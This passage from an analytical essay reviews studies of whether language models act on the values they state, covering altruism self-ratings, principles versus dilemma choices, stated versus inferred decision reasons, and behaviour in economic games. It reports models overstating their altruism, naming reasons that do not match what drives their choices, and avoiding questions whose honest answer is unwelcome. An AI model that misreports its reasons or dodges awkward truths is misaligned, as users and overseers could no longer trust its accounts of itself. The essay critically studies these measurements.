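The researchers call the chosen values "enacted", but people and models alike were picking multiple-choice answers to somebody else's problem, so the researchers observed no conduct. The result therefore compares two kinds of professed values. The experiment couldn't detect any further gap between what people choose in imagination and what they do in reality.

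The two correlations are also imprecise, because each covers only ten values. If we treat those ten as a sample, a true correlation anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.8 could have produced the human figure, and the range for the models is similar. The experiment therefore can't show whether models are less consistent than people or equally consistent.

Other figures in the paper are better evidence of a resemblance between humans and models. The average human and model profiles correlated at 0.91 on the questionnaire and 0.99 in the dilemmas. Two groups that state similar values and choose similar values in the dilemmas must depart from their stated values in similar ways. If both measures are put on a common scale, these figures imply that the human and model departures correlate at roughly 0.9.

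But the way GPT-4o and Qwen wrote the options may explain why people and models departed from their stated values in the same way. If the options for power sounded rude and the options for benevolence sounded thoughtful, both groups would avoid power in the dilemmas, whatever they had answered on the questionnaire. Two experts matched a sample of the options to the intended values with 91% accuracy, but that doesn't show that the options were equally appealing.

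The similarity also holds only for averages. In the dilemmas, every pair of models had a correlation of 0.99 or 1.00, while the correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of the human variation may be noise, because each person answered only about 107 questions and gave the same answer to repeated questions 69% of the time, whereas most of the models answered all 15,000 questions in five different wordings. But noise seems unlikely to explain why some pairs of people chose nearly opposite values. The models showed the same lack of variety in economic games.

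In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues told four models which value to look for, and the models picked the matching option 88.7% of the time. They did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who strongly holds the value, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by 3.9 percentage points on average. The researchers call this resistance to role-play. The lower scores may instead reflect realistic role-play, since a person who values achievement doesn't always choose the most ambitious option.

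### Claims of altruism

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) tested 24 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for a gap between how altruistic they say they are and how altruistically they choose. Each model rated itself from 1 to 7 on 15 statements about altruism, then chose between a selfish and an altruistic option in 17 situations, such as whether to relax on a free Saturday or help a neighbour move house.

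The models chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time, but their self-ratings were equivalent to 77.5% on Andric's scale. Eighteen of the 24 models overstated their altruism by more than five percentage points. Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap, with a self-rating of 89% and an altruistic choice rate of 56%. Llama 3.1 8B understated its altruism, with a self-rating of 45% and an altruistic choice rate of 62%.

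The average gap of 12 points depends on how Andric converted the ratings. The average rating was 5.65 out of 7, which becomes (5.65 − 1)/6, or 77.5%. But a self-rating of 5.65 is not a prediction that the model will make the altruistic choice 77.5% of the time. An average rating of 4.94 would have removed the gap, and neither rating is obviously more honest than the other. The five-point threshold is also very strict for a test with 17 situations, because a different answer in one of them changes a model's score by 5.9 points.

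We can avoid the conversion by asking whether models that rate themselves as more altruistic also choose more altruistically. The correlation was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.66. The self-ratings may therefore predict a model's choices fairly well or not at all.

The choices are hard to interpret. Andric told the models that they were advising a friend, so they were recommending sacrifices for somebody else to make. In one situation, they had to recommend either swimming out to a drowning stranger or waiting for help. Waiting counted as selfish, although it may be sensible advice. In a pilot version with a third, balanced option, all the models chose that option every time. The selfish choices appeared only after Andric removed it, so they may be weak evidence of what the models would do with a free choice. No people took the test, so we also don't know whether people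 would have overstated their altruism more or less than the models did.

### General principles and particular cases

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from people's choices. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) applied this distinction to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They wrote 23 general questions and paired each with several concrete scenarios. For example, they asked whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then whether a self-driving car should swerve away from five pedestrians and hit somebody else.

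GPT-4.1 answered yes to the general question and chose to swerve when that meant hitting one person instead of five, but not when it meant hitting two instead of five. Gu and colleagues count this as a departure from its stated principle. Someone trying to save the most lives would swerve in both cases, but a person could consistently accept one death to save five and not accept two.

The researchers estimated how often each model favoured a principle in ten paraphrases of the general question and how often it followed the principle in the scenarios. The deviation is the absolute difference between the two proportions. A model that favoured a principle 90% of the time and followed it 50% of the time would have a deviation of 0.4. The table shows the average deviations.

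| Kind of question | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 0.241 | 0.423 |
| Risk | 0.466 | 0.260 |
| Equality and fairness | 0.203 | 0.248 |
| Reciprocity | 0.617 | 0.288 |
| Other | 0.321 | 0.632 |
| All 23 questions | 0.371 | 0.355 |

The two models departed from their stated principles by almost the same amount overall, but on different kinds of questions. GPT-4.1 did so most on questions about reciprocity, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did so much more in moral dilemmas than on questions about reciprocity. A model and a person could differ in the same way. If both depart from their principles about a third of the time, the person might do so when sharing money and the model when weighing lives.

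Some of the questions don't measure the model's own values. One asks whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner, which calls for a prediction about people. In the matching scenario, the model has to choose a partner while playing Peter or Kate. A model that answers the two differently hasn't failed to live up to a value it stated.

Gu and colleagues also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but left it out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions. It made a choice in many of the concrete scenarios. If a model gives a neutral answer to a general question, there is no stated principle for its choices to contradict, so the measured gap between principles and choices depends partly on whether the researchers accept neutral answers.

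*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 24 models act on the values they state, using 16 values such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. It ranked each model's values from abstract comparisons between two values, and again from the model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, the two rankings correlated at about 0.2. When it could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, which left only the comparisons on which it had a definite view, the correlation rose to about 0.7.

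When the models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many models, because they picked a side too rarely to produce a reliable ranking. The same model can seem to follow its stated values fairly well or hardly at all, depending on which answers the researchers allow. This makes it risky to compare a gap measured in models with one measured in people by a different method.

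Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's stated ranking in its system prompt. This often widened the gap, including for all the Claude models. The gap therefore doesn't seem to arise simply because models lack a reminder of what they stated.

### The reasons models give

A model may also be wrong about why it made a choice. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The models also named the attribute that mattered most.

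The researchers inferred the most important attribute from each model's earlier choices, using the formula

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ βᵢdᵢ

where *p* is the probability of choosing option A, dᵢ is the number of levels by which A is better on attribute i, and βᵢ is the weight of that attribute. β₀ allows for a general preference for whichever option has the label A. The attribute with the largest βᵢdᵢ in favour of the predicted choice counts as the reason for it.

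The models' choices followed a pattern that their explanations only partly described. The formula predicted 80.4% of their choices in new problems, but the attribute that a model named matched the inferred reason only 61.0% of the time.

Part of the mismatch may come from how a reason is defined. Suppose that efficacy has a weight of 0.9 and adherence a weight of 0.6, and that drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on adherence. Efficacy contributes 0.9 and adherence 1.2, so adherence is the inferred reason. A model that names efficacy counts as wrong, even though it gives efficacy more weight per level. Mismatches were more common in close cases like this. The stated and inferred reasons differed 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the two largest contributions were closest, compared with 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

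But the inferred reasons affected the models' choices more often than the stated ones did. In 314 cases where the two differed, Freedman and Toni removed the information about one attribute at a time. Removing the inferred reason changed the choice in 59% of cases, while removing the stated one changed it in 36%. This suggests that if a model gives money away and says it wanted to be fair, its explanation isn't enough to establish why it gave. The experiment doesn't show that models misreport their moral motives, though, because the choices had little to do with morality.

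### Generous on tests and selfish in games

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared preferences measured by standard tests with behaviour in games. The study used three open models from 2026: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model took 15 tests, with questions about dividing money or paying to help the environment. Economists and psychologists had developed most of these tests for people.

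The models then played three games for tokens with a partner that followed a fixed rule, which the prompt explained. One was a public goods game. In another, both players could lose money if they contributed too little, and in the third, they drew on a shared resource that could collapse. To compare the tests with the games, the researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to different outcomes. Apart from a constant scale, they wrote the value of an outcome as

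U = *m*[(1 − *a*)X + *a*Y] − *q*|X − Y| + *e*E

where X is the model's money, Y is the partner's money and E is the effect on the environment. The weights *m*, *q* and *e* apply to money, inequality and the environment, and *a* is the share of the weight on money that goes to the partner.

In the tests, all three models weighted the partner's money about as much as their own (*a* was about one half). In the games, *a* was close to zero. The weight on the environment was also lower in every game than in the tests.

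A simplified public goods game shows how much the value of *a* matters. Suppose that, ignoring inequality and the environment, each token a player contributes returns 0.4 tokens to her and 0.8 to her partner, so she loses 0.6 overall. If *a* is one half, contributing a token changes the money term by 0.5 × (−0.6) + 0.5 × 0.8, or +0.1, so she should contribute everything. If *a* is zero, the change is −0.6 and she should contribute nothing.

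The researchers used the models' preferences from the tests to predict their choices in the last round of each game, when no later rounds could affect the decision. All three models earned more for themselves than predicted in all three games. The difference was especially large for Muse Glimmer and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept much more of the money than their test answers implied.

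The tokens were worthless to the models in both the tests and the games, so real money can't explain why the models became more selfish in the games. The tests also asked the models for choices, so the result only resembles the human gap between generous words and selfish actions. The models may have treated the games as problems with a best answer because the payoffs were numerical and the partner's strategy was known, whereas a question about dividing money more readily raises the issue of fairness.

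Abels and colleagues note that researchers trust such tests for people partly because the results predict the choices people make when money is at stake. If the same tests fail to predict models' choices, models differ from people in this respect. However, no people played these particular games, so we don't know how well the tests would have predicted their behaviour.

Estimates from one game generally helped predict the models' choices in the others. The models' choices in games therefore followed somewhat stable priorities, which the tests failed to capture.

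The models also applied an assigned value unevenly across games. When told to care only about the environment, which would mean giving it a weight of 1, they gave it an average weight of 0.99 in the game with a risk of collective loss and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the game with a shared resource.

### Temptation, cost and self-image

Anna kept eight dollars at least partly because she wanted them. A model gives up nothing by being generous, so although it can write as someone who wants the money would, temptation in the ordinary sense can't explain why its choices differ from its stated values.

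Self-image is another likely cause of the human gap. People like to think of themselves as fair, and when fairness would put them at a disadvantage, they may find a reason to make an exception. Gu and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-4.1 that looks very similar. It agreed that employees' pay should depend on how much they contribute. It then chose greed as the explanation for why a colleague who had contributed 5% less than the others insisted on equal bonuses. When the prompt put GPT-4.1 in that colleague's position, it chose the explanation that performance is hard to measure.

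A person who answered like this would probably be protecting her income or her opinion of herself, but GPT-4.1 had no bonus to protect. It could have learned from text that people explain their own demands more kindly than other people's, and imitated them. This would still be a human pattern, and it might be useful to a researcher who only wanted to predict excuses. But it wouldn't show that the model will act selfishly when it has something to gain.

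Researchers could test whether the gap between stated values and choices has similar causes in models and people by varying those causes. In Brañas-Garza and colleagues' dictator games, certain payment reduced people's gifts out of £5 but not out of £1. If a model's choices also departed from its stated values only when the prompt described a larger sum as real, the model would at least have learned when people are tempted. If reversing the order of the options changed its choices just as much, the gap would have more to do with the test's design than with temptation.

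### Choices that models have to carry out

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) objects that the revealed preferences in Gu and colleagues' experiment were hypothetical, because the models' choices had no consequences. In Wang, Lobanova and colleagues' experiments, 20 models chose between two tasks and then had to start on the one they had picked, so a model that chose to convert 160 Roman numerals instead of 80 had more work to do.

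The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. A model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one an estimated 14% of the time.

A choice that determines what the model does next is closer to conduct than an answer about an imaginary mother or a drowning stranger. But Wang and colleagues did not compare these choices with the same models' stated values, and they had no human participants, so their results do not establish that models share the human failing of claiming to value honesty while avoiding awkward questions. Avoiding a question is also different from answering it dishonestly.

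Answers to vignettes are no substitute for observing what models do as agents, when they use software tools to carry out tasks. An agent has to recognise a moral choice without being told about it or given a list of options, as it would be in a vignette, and its actions can affect people outside the conversation.
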